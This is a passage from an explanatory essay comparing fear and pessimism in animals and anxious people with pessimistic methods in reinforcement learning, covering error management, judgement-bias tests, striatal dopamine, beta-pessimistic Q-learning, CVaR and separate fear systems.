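Suppose one in ten snake-like shapes is a snake and the rest are sticks. If missing a snake is only as bad as stepping away from a stick, people should step away only when what they see fits a snake at least nine times as well as a stick. If missing a snake is 50 times as bad, the threshold drops from 9 to 0.18, so they should step away even when what they see fits a stick five times as well as a snake. At that threshold, the chance that the shape is a snake is only about 2%.

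Haselton and Nettle describe overreacting to a possible snake as a bias towards believing it is one, but they count people as believing something if they behave or reason as if it were true. By that definition, a person who steps back from something they consider 98% likely to be a stick believes it is a snake.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that this confuses behavioural bias with cognitive bias. A behavioural bias means making one kind of error more often than another. A cognitive bias means holding beliefs that depart systematically from what the evidence supports. A difference in harm between the two errors is enough to justify the behavioural bias. If one error does *z* times as much harm as the other, someone with accurate beliefs should guard against the more harmful one once the probability of the danger exceeds 1/(1 + *z*). This threshold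 is 50% when the errors are equally harmful, 10% when *z* is 9 and 1% when *z* is 99.

People who go to almost any length to avoid one error may overestimate the chance of danger, overestimate the harm it would do, or be unusually confident that they are in a situation where one error does more harm than the other. Any mixture of these can produce the same choices, so behaviour alone is weak evidence of its cause.

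On this view, a false belief is useful only if something prevents the animal from combining accurate beliefs with a suitable threshold. Suppose an animal's nervous system can trigger flight only when the estimated chance of a predator exceeds 50%, although the best threshold is 0.5%. Estimates a hundred times too high would make the animal flee at the right moments, but they would also mislead it in any other decision that used them, such as how long to stay hidden. An animal with both a suitable threshold and estimates ten times too high would flee when the true chance was only 0.05%, and would lose ten times as much by fleeing as it saved on average.

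Thresholds seem to be adjustable. Nesse points out that a sea slug withdraws less after repeated harmless touches, and that repeated attacks make animals quicker to flee. The adjustment can go wrong, as when people react to a panic attack as if they had met a real danger, which often happens and makes the next attack more likely. Evidence that experience changes thresholds weakens the general case for false beliefs, although it doesn't show that animals can set thresholds as finely as they need to.

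Some human errors look like biased estimates. Haselton and Nettle cite experiments in which John Neuhoff moved loudspeakers along cables. Listeners judged that sounds growing louder were moving faster than matched sounds that were fading, and were closer when the distance was the same. In another experiment they cite, people overestimated how often pictures of snakes were paired with electric shocks. A low threshold for fleeing doesn't easily explain why people would misjudge a distance or a frequency.

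### Tests with ambiguous cues

Animals can't report their estimates, so researchers infer them from responses to ambiguous cues. Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl published the first well-known test of this kind in 2004. They taught rats to press a lever after one tone to get food, and to leave it alone after another to avoid a burst of unpleasant noise. They then kept some rats in unpredictable housing and played all the rats tones between the two they had learned. The rats from unpredictable housing were slower to press the lever after tones close to the food tone, and tended to press it less often.

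Many researchers have since used versions of this test to study animal welfare. Lagisz and colleagues combined 71 studies of 22 species in *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (2020). Animals in better conditions generally responded more often as if they expected something good. The effect was small when the analysis included all cues and larger when it left out the cues used in training.

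The results fit the idea that bad conditions make animals expect worse outcomes. But a rat might also press less because it has become more averse to the noise or less interested in food, which is the problem McKay and Efferson describe. The tests also can't show that animals overestimate danger, only that a bias has shifted, because they compare animals with one another and not with the true odds. An intermediate tone has no established meaning, so there is no correct estimate to compare with the rat's.

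### Novel objects and the tail of the striatum

Mice often approach an unfamiliar object, retreat and approach it again. Part of this behaviour depends on dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a brain region involved in learning and action. Elsewhere in the striatum, dopamine often signals that an outcome was better than expected.

*Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli* (Menegas et al., 2018) found that dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum rose with the novelty and intensity of a stimulus but did not track the value of rewards. Mice whose neurons supplying this dopamine had been destroyed still retreated from new or intense stimuli at first but, unlike other mice, did not keep avoiding them. Mice therefore seem to learn avoidance through this dopamine, but may not need it for the first retreat.

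Akiti and colleagues followed up in 2022 with *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, which tracked mice that were free to explore a new object. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum discouraged close contact with the object, and differences in the dopamine response predicted which mice would keep their distance. In the model they fitted to this behaviour, novelty sets an initial prediction of threat, which the mouse corrects as it learns what the object does.

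Mahajan and Seymour interpret the fear of novelty as a pessimistic starting value. For example, an object might start at −10, and each harmless visit might move its value 20% of the remaining distance to 0. The value would be −3.3 after five visits and −1.1 after ten. This bias is the closest in this section to a penalty for scarce data, because it is largest for the things the animal knows least about and fades with experience. It can also cause pessimistic underexploration, because a mouse that never goes near the object can't find out that it is harmless.

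A low starting value can be accurate. If one new object in fifty is dangerous and familiar objects almost never are, a mouse is right to expect more harm from a new one. Researchers would have to know how dangerous new objects were in the environment where its ancestors evolved to call its fear a biased belief.

A single starting value also can't explain why mice alternate between approach and retreat. Mahajan and Seymour describe a newer proposal in which the brain combines several value functions with different starting values. The mixture depends on how strongly the animal currently suspects a threat, so the same mouse can be bold at one moment and wary the next.

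### Learning more from bad outcomes

A learner updates its estimate by a fraction of the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what it expected. This fraction is the learning rate. If the rate is higher for disappointments than for pleasant surprises, the learner undervalues anything unpredictable.

Suppose one option always pays 20, and another pays 0 or 40 with equal probability. The learner moves its estimate 10% of the way towards an outcome that is better than expected and 20% of the way towards one that is worse. The estimate for the steady option settles at 20. The estimate for the variable one settles, on average, where upward and downward moves balance:

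0.1 × (40 − *V*) = 0.2 × *V*

which gives a value *V* of 13.3, although the option pays 20 on average. Further experience doesn't correct this, because the error comes from how the learner updates and not from a lack of data. The result is similar to risk aversion.

Niv and colleagues tested this idea in 2012. As Mahajan and Seymour describe the experiment, people learned the values of pictures whose payoffs had the same average but varied by different amounts. A model with separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors explained their choices better than an ordinary model or one in which larger rewards count for progressively less. People who avoided the pictures with more variable payoffs tended to learn more from negative errors. Brain scans showed matching signals in the nucleus accumbens, another part of the striatum, which suggests that risk aversion arises during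 learning, not only at the moment of choice.

The same asymmetry can produce a false belief about danger. If a shock follows a tone 10% of the time, and the animal's learning rate for shocks is three times its rate for safe outcomes, its estimate of the probability of a shock settles around 25%. Someone who measured that estimate at one moment would find a biased belief, but the bias would come from the way the animal learns.

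### Conflicting results in anxious people

If learning too fast from bad outcomes contributes to anxiety, anxious people should have higher learning rates for punishment. Pike and Robinson found this in a 2022 meta-analysis of 27 studies of people with anxiety or depression.

Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023) found the opposite in a large experiment, reported in *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*. They tested 369 people online and then repeated the study with 629 others. On each of 200 trials, participants chose between two pictures. One usually had the better chance of earning money but sometimes triggered a scream mixed with a high-pitched sound. The other never triggered the sound. The probabilities kept changing, so participants had to learn them from experience.

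People who felt more anxious during the task chose the safe picture more often and earned less. They also had slightly lower learning rates for the unpleasant sound. The correlations were −0.09 in the first group and −0.06 in the second, on a scale from −1 to 1.

This is weak evidence against the meta-analysis, because the measure was unreliable. When 57 participants returned at least ten days later, their new punishment learning rates correlated at −0.45 with the old ones, so people with high rates the first time tended to have low rates the second time. The link with anxiety also depended on how the rates were estimated.

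*Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023) describes a study that may explain some of the conflicting results. People prone to worry learned more from threats than from safe outcomes, while people with bodily symptoms such as sweating and muscle tension learned more from safe outcomes. A study that combines both groups could therefore find an effect in either direction, or none.

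Yamamori and colleagues found that how people weighed the outcomes better explained the avoidance. Anxious participants gave more weight to the sound relative to the money, and this accounted for more than four times as much of the link between anxiety and avoidance as the learning rate did. However, participants had set the volume themselves, and this effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis took into account how unpleasant they found the sound. If the sound really was worse for the anxious participants, it was reasonable for them to avoid it. The study is also about anxiety during a task, since general symptoms of anxiety did not predict avoidance in either group.

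### Avoidance without a false belief

People sometimes avoid things that they have just learned are harmless. In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* (Sharp, Russek and colleagues, 2022), 192 people chose between two keys. Each key could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither, and participants learned the changing probabilities by watching. Before each choice, the screen showed whether a gold circle would earn a point or a black circle would lose one. The other color had no effect on that trial.

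Participants often avoided the key that tended to produce black circles, even when black circles caused no loss. They were more flexible about gold circles, and they didn't avoid the black-circle key significantly less in the half of the task where losses were rarer. The screen displayed the values throughout each decision, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation.

In simulations, an agent that always avoided black circles but otherwise followed the instructions lost no more points than a fully flexible agent, although it earned fewer. The habit may therefore save mental effort but miss some rewards. Sharp and colleagues also found signs that chronic worriers rely on it more, but they call this preliminary and recommend larger samples.

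Fear can also suppress action directly. Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested 58 healthy people and 43 with anxiety or depression. Some cues required participants to press a button to avoid losing points, and others required them to hold back. In the model that best explained their choices, the tendency to press after a threatening cue is

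learned value of pressing + general tendency to act + avoidance bias × value of the cue

Suppose a participant has learned that pressing is worth −0.2 and holding back is worth −0.8, so pressing is better. The cue itself has a value of −0.5 because it often precedes a loss. Leaving out the general tendency to act, an avoidance bias of 1.5 adds 1.5 × −0.5 = −0.75 to the value of pressing, for a total of −0.95. This is below −0.8, so the participant tends to hold back and lose points despite having learned that pressing is better.

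The avoidance bias was stronger in people with anxiety or depression, especially when they were waiting for a possible electric shock. Reflexively holding back from a threat isn't always cautious. It is often the careful choice in daily life, but in this task it caused the losses that participants were trying to avoid.

### A separate value system for harm

Several researchers have proposed that the brain stores expected punishment separately from expected reward, much as engineers train a safety critic alongside an ordinary one. Mahajan and Seymour argue that this separation prevents later rewards, however large, from overwriting a memory of harm.

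Suppose an animal loses 50 in an attack on its first visit to a berry patch and gains 5 from berries on every later visit. If it stores a single value for the patch, starting at 0, and has a learning rate of 0.2, the attack lowers that value to −10. After five good visits the value is slightly positive, and the animal has no record that the patch was once dangerous.

Storing expected reward and expected harm separately doesn't by itself change the animal's estimate of a visit's value. If both are learned at the same rate and the animal subtracts expected harm from expected reward, the total after every visit is the same as if it had stored a single combined value. Each safe visit lowers the expected harm, even though the berries themselves don't affect it.

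Learning harm separately from reward matters if the harm estimate fades slowly. If each safe visit reduces expected harm by only 2%, the animal needs 35 safe visits before the patch looks worthwhile again, even though it learns the value of the berries as quickly as before. A separate harm value can also override reward, for example by ruling out any place where expected harm is above a limit.

Experiments on fear suggest that memories of harm can persist through many safe experiences. When a cue that once predicted a shock appears repeatedly without one, the fear fades but sometimes returns. Yamamori and Robinson explain that the safe experiences may create a second, competing memory and leave the first intact. People who tended to form new safety memories were more likely to become afraid again than those who revised the old memory. In rodents, reducing the shocks gradually instead of stopping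 them abruptly made fear less likely to return. These findings support a lasting memory of danger, but they don't establish that the brain keeps it in a separate value system.

If a fear system's influence were constant, it would keep an animal away from food long after the danger had passed. In a model that Mahajan and Seymour discuss, the influence of fear rises and falls with the average size of recent prediction errors. Fear has more control over behaviour when outcomes are surprising, and reward learning takes over as they become predictable. If reward learning fails to take over, avoidance can persist, which they suggest as one explanation for some anxiety disorders.

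But prediction errors are an imperfect measure of ignorance. If a cue leads to a shock half the time, an animal that knows the exact odds is still wrong by 0.5 on every trial. Its fear would stay strong even though it had nothing left to learn.

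## Pessimistic value learning as a model of anxiety

Several research groups have built pessimism into simulated agents to see whether the agents behave like anxious people or timid mice. Depending on the model, the pessimism comes from doubt about the agent's own later choices, from rare bad outcomes or from recent surprises. None of these is a penalty for scarce data, so the comparison between engineered and animal pessimism is limited.

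### Expecting to choose badly

Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action at every later step. In 2003, Chris Gaskett proposed beta-pessimistic Q-learning, which partly assumes the opposite. It values the next state at

(1 − β) × value of its best action + β × value of its worst action

where β is a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the rule is ordinary Q-learning. At 1, the agent expects to take the worst action every time.

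Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, used this rule to model anxiety. A danger matters less now if one can avoid it later. For example, cars can kill pedestrians, but someone who expects to obey the traffic lights gains little safety by staying indoors. Zorowitz and colleagues propose that anxious people wrongly expect to fail to avoid danger later.

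Suppose a corridor ends in a loss of 10. At each junction, the agent can leave and lose nothing, or walk on. Later outcomes count as much as immediate ones. The table gives the value of each junction.

| | Last junction | One junction back | Two junctions back |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| β = 0.5 | −5 | −2.5 | −1.25 |
| β = 0.9 | −9 | −8.1 | −7.3 |

At the last junction, leaving is worth 0 and walking on is worth −10, so the junction is worth −5 when β is 0.5. One junction back, leaving is still worth 0 and walking on is worth −5, so that junction is worth −2.5. When β is 0, the agent has no fear at any junction because it expects to leave in time.

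The pessimistic agent would leave in time too. At each junction it takes the action with the highest value, so its expectation of choosing badly is false. That expectation can still make it miss reward. If the last junction has food worth 3, an ordinary agent collects it and then leaves. One junction earlier, a pessimistic agent with β at 0.5 values walking on at 3 − 5 = −2, so it leaves without the food.

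The values for β = 0.5 would be correct for an agent that took the wrong turn half the time. Low values near a danger are therefore a distortion only if the agent has more control than it expects. Zorowitz and colleagues note that the pessimism could also be about the environment, for example a belief that the exits won't open. The two beliefs can produce much the same behaviour, although a therapist might treat them differently.

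### Which symptoms the model reproduces

Zorowitz and colleagues simulated an agent on an open grid with one rewarding square and one harmful square. With β at 0, every square except the harmful one had a positive value, because the agent could always walk to the reward. With β at 0.5, negative values spread outwards from the harmful square. With β at 1, they spread further, and the agent took a longer detour around the harmful square. These results resemble three common features of anxiety disorders: exaggerated estimates of threat, fear that spreads to harmless situations, and avoidance long before any danger.

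The model also reproduces results from a laboratory game in which people earn money by pumping up a virtual balloon. They can stop and keep the money, but lose it if the balloon bursts. Anxious people tend to stop earlier. In a simplified version, each pump earns 1 point. The first pump is safe, the second bursts the balloon 10% of the time, the third 20% of the time and the fourth always. An agent with β at 0 stops after three pumps and averages 2.16 points. An agent with β at 0.5 values holding 3 points at only 1.5, because it gives half the weight to pumping again and bursting the balloon. It therefore stops after two pumps and averages 1.8 points.

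In another task, people avoid a route that begins with a large loss even if a larger gain follows. An earlier explanation is that they stop thinking about a route once they see the loss. In the beta-pessimistic model, they consider the whole route but expect to miss the gain. Suppose a loss of 70 leads to a choice between gaining 140 and losing 20. With β at 0.5, the two outcomes of that choice are weighted equally, so the route is worth −70 + 70 − 10 = −10 and the agent prefers an alternative worth 0. If the gain rises to 180, the route is worth 10 and the agent takes it. Someone who had stopped thinking at the loss wouldn't respond to the larger gain, so an experiment that varied the gain could distinguish the two explanations.

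The model also predicts that anxiety won't affect a decision if no further choices follow it. Zorowitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gathered points while a virtual predator approached. More anxious people fled earlier when the predator was slow enough to leave time for further decisions, but not when it was fast. This supports the model. However, the model can't explain why anxious or depressed people had a stronger tendency to hold back in the task that Mkrtchian and colleagues used, because nothing later in that task depended on a participant's choice.

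Because fear spreads to many situations, it may also outlast the belief that caused it. If therapy corrected the belief and set β to 0, an agent that learns from experience would keep its low stored values for every junction until it updated them. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why anxiety often returns after treatment.

All these results come from simulations. Zorowitz and colleagues compared the direction of each effect with published findings, but they didn't fit the model to individual people's choices or measure anyone's β. Other assumptions can produce similar behaviour. Muñiz Jiménez, Mijangos and Bouzas (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Anxiety*, simulated agents that walked beside a cliff and sometimes took a different action from the one selected. Greater sensitivity to punishment contributed more to avoidance and the spread of fear than faster learning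 from punishment did. Yamamori and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, whose avoidance depended more on how they weighed the outcomes than on how fast they learned.

### Timid and bold mice

Other models use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the worst outcomes. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) applies CVaR to the behavior of 26 mice that Akiti and colleagues recorded exploring a new object. All the mice first approached cautiously, with their tails behind them. Nine timid mice never approached any other way. The other 17 eventually approached with their tails exposed, and 12 of these, which Shen and Dayan call brave, later spent less time at the object.

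Each simulated mouse has an urge to explore that weakens while the mouse is at the object and recovers while it is away. The mouse also imagines a predator that becomes more likely to notice it the longer it stays. Suppose the mouse estimates the chance of being noticed at 28% in the second step of a visit and, if it is still unnoticed, 30% in the third. Its estimated risk for a three-step visit is then 1 − 0.72 × 0.7, or about 50%. If many safe two-step visits lower the second-step estimate to 5%, the three-step risk falls to about 34%. That risk can't fall much further until the mouse stays for a third step, because shorter visits provide no evidence about that step.

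There was no predator, so every visit was evidence of safety. In the fitted model, brave mice began with flexible expectations and thought long visits fairly safe. One such mouse's expected risk was close to zero after ten visits. Timid mice expected more danger from long visits and revised their expectations slowly. Their urge to explore faded before they had learned that the object was safe, which Shen and Dayan describe as a form of self-censoring. The model predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually approach with confidence, but this might take a very long time.

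The model can't show whether timid mice are more risk-averse or expect more danger. Shen and Dayan could explain the same mouse's behaviour with strong risk aversion and a mild expectation of danger, or with weaker risk aversion and a stronger expectation of danger. A version with no risk aversion fitted the behaviour equally well when each mouse had its own expectations, but a version in which the mice differed only in risk aversion did not. With nine adjustable parameters for each mouse, a good fit is only moderate evidence for the model.

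More experience could help distinguish the explanations. A mouse that merely expects too much danger should become bold once it has enough evidence of safety, while a risk-averse mouse should remain cautious wherever some real danger persists.

### Worry as planning

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) applied CVaR to people's choices in a task with two successive decisions. According to Mahajan and Seymour, many of the participants were highly risk-averse. They also describe a later model that treats worry and rumination as planning, from *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (Gagne and Dayan, 2022). Between actions, the agent mentally replays possible events to improve its value estimates, and it chooses what to replay with CVaR as its objective.

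Someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes has more reason to think about them. Suppose an accident happens 1% of the time. It gets 1% of the weight in an ordinary average, but 20% in an average over the worst 5% of cases. Working out how to prevent the accident is therefore more valuable to a risk-averse planner, who may think about it often. On this account, worry can be a sensible way to pursue an extremely cautious goal. The fitted choices show that people can be risk-averse, but they don't measure how much those people worry.

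Nested CVaR applies the same level of risk at every step in a series of choices. One alternative, precommitted CVaR, sets the level at the first choice. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, warn that existing psychological tasks distinguish poorly between these two forms and a third.

### Telling the models apart

Beta-pessimism and CVaR are hard to tell apart in the balloon game, because both can make an agent stop early. *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* applies CVaR to the same game that Zorowitz and colleagues explained with beta-pessimism. Mahajan and Seymour list designing tasks that separate the two as an open problem.

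Some of the earlier examples do separate them, at least in principle. Action A always gives a reward of 5. The familiar action D gives 7 with 99% probability and −93 with 1% probability. The untried action C has an estimated value of 9 and a true value of −100. The table is for a network that predicts a constant 9 for C and an agent that knows the corridor well.

| | Beta-pessimism | CVaR (worst 5%) | Penalty for scarce data |
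|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with reliable exits | Fear at every junction | No fear | Almost no fear |
| A or D | Takes D | Takes A | Takes D |
| A or C | Takes C | Takes C | Takes A |

Each kind of pessimism guards against something the other two don't. In the corridor, nothing happens by chance and the agent always leaves in time, so even the worst outcome is 0 and CVaR has no effect. Beta-pessimism doesn't affect the choice between A and D, because no decisions follow that choice. It doesn't protect the agent from C either, since the agent still takes the action with the highest estimate.

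An experiment with people would be less clear-cut, because participants might not trust the exits. If someone suspected that the last exit would jam 1% of the time, averaging the worst 5% of outcomes would give that junction a value of −2, and a risk-averse person would fear it too. Researchers would need to measure participants' beliefs about the exits as well as their choices.

### Handing control to a fear system

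Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, built the model mentioned earlier in which fear has more control when outcomes are surprising. Its fear system learns only about punishment, while an ordinary system learns Q-values from rewards and punishments together. The agent then scores its actions as follows:

score of withdrawing = (1 − ω) × Q-value + ω × expected punishment

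score of any other action = (1 − ω) × Q-value

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, is the fear system's share of control. It is proportional to the average size of recent prediction errors.

Suppose approaching has a Q-value of 2, withdrawing has a Q-value of 0 and the expected punishment is 3. With ω at 0.5, withdrawing scores 1.5 and approaching scores 1, so the agent tends to withdraw. When ω drops to 0.1, withdrawing scores 0.3 and approaching scores 1.8, so the agent tends to approach, even though it expects the same punishment.

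Mahajan and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with painful squares. A fixed weight of 0.5 reduced the total pain during learning but made the agent slower to reach its goal. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures because fear kept it from finding the goal. With the flexible weight, the agent suffered almost as little pain as with a fixed 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. The team tuned the flexible weight for each grid, so the result shows that a good setting exists but not how an animal would find it.

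The weight settled at 0.42 instead of 0. One move in ten went astray at random, so surprises continued after the agent had learned the layout. The weight and all the expected punishments started at 0, so the fear system had no influence until something surprising happened. It couldn't have protected the agent from a fatal first mistake. A penalty for scarce data, by contrast, is largest before the first try.

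The team then tested 28 healthy people in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a participant had to touch a jellyfish or pull back, and the wrong choice usually led to a painful electric shock. During the first half of the experiment, two of the four kinds of jellyfish gave shocks half the time, whatever the participant did. After that, the correct choice prevented these shocks 80% of the time.

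A model with a flexible fear weight explained the choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed weight. However, direct measures of the participants' tendency to withdraw showed no statistically significant effect. Because uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, the better fit might reflect something else that changed with practice. Mahajan and colleagues say that a stricter test would include cues that become less predictable.

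### Comparing engineered and animal pessimism

Missing data trigger most engineered pessimism, whether the algorithm counts records, compares critics or penalises unusual actions. A mouse's fear of new objects has a similar trigger, but animals also fear familiar cues that predict harm. Safety critics resemble this second kind of fear because they learn from recorded failures. In beta-pessimism, the trigger is the presence of a bad option. A beta-pessimistic robot would give a path along a cliff edge a low value even after ten thousand safe walks, because it could still step off.

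Animal fear should grow with the stakes, since the smoke-detector principle justifies more false alarms when an attack would do more harm. The caution produced by beta-pessimism and CVaR also grows with the possible loss. If the loss at the end of the corridor were 100 instead of 10, the values for β = 0.5 would be −50, −25 and −12.5. A penalty of 6/√*n*, however, subtracts 3 from any action with four records, whether that action could scratch the robot or destroy it. An engineer can make the whole penalty larger where mistakes do more harm, but the formula doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

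The penalty of 6/√*n* fades with experience, much as a mouse loses its fear of a harmless object. The penalty in conservative Q-learning doesn't fade if α stays fixed. Beta-pessimism doesn't fade either, because β doesn't change as the agent learns the corridor. CVaR lowers an action's value as long as the danger is real. Persistent caution may therefore mean that an animal lacks evidence of safety, or that it has the evidence and still weights the worst case heavily.

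Most engineered penalties are included in a single value, and beta-pessimism and CVaR also use a single value. Safety critics and the fear system of Mahajan and colleagues estimate expected harm separately. In one of Mahajan and colleagues' simulated mazes, a reward of 1 lay beyond squares that inflicted at least 0.5 of pain, and a reward of 0.1 was available without pain. An ordinary agent chose the two rewards about equally often, but the stronger an agent's fear system was, the more often it took the smaller one. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a single system with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly, so this behaviour doesn't show that the brain has two systems.

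Engineers have also used separate values in a physical robot. Mahajan and Seymour describe experiments in which a small wheeled robot learned one policy for rewards and another for punishments. Learning to avoid punishment early on helped it reach its goals later.

The effect of avoidance on learning depends on whether the agent collects its own data. A timid mouse that keeps its visits short never learns that longer ones are safe. An online agent can get stuck in the same way, either because pessimism makes it explore too little or because its safety critic rejects harmless actions. An offline learner can't get stuck this way, at least during training, because avoiding an action doesn't change its dataset. The comparison with anxiety is therefore weakest for offline learning, where engineers rely on pessimism most.

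Biologists usually explain animal caution by the harm of missing a danger, but some of it could also counter overestimation, as pessimism does in reinforcement learning. An animal that chose the most promising of many feeding sites would tend to overestimate that site's value, just as a policy tends to overestimate the value of the actions it selects. None of the models of anxiety described here tests this possibility.

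Beta-pessimism could serve both purposes. In the earlier example of ten worthless actions, the highest estimate averages 1.54 and the lowest −1.54, so a β of 0.5 would remove the bias entirely. In the corridor, where the estimates are already correct, the same β introduces errors.

Mahajan and Seymour claim that methods such as worst-case optimisation, CVaR and constrained decision processes give precise accounts of anxiety, risk aversion and defensive reflexes. They also argue that biological mechanisms, such as innate fears and a flexible fear system, could help artificial agents explore safely. In their view, an anxious person might have an overly cautious goal, as in the CVaR models, or might pursue an ordinary goal with a biased method, as when a fear system keeps too much control.

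The equations are precise, but so far researchers often can't tell from the data which of them describes a particular animal or person, as Shen and Dayan found with their mice. Mahajan and Seymour's review covers engineering methods designed for safety, but not conservative Q-learning or taking the lower of two critics' estimates. Its case for a shared logic therefore doesn't extend to the pessimism that engineers use to correct a critic's errors.
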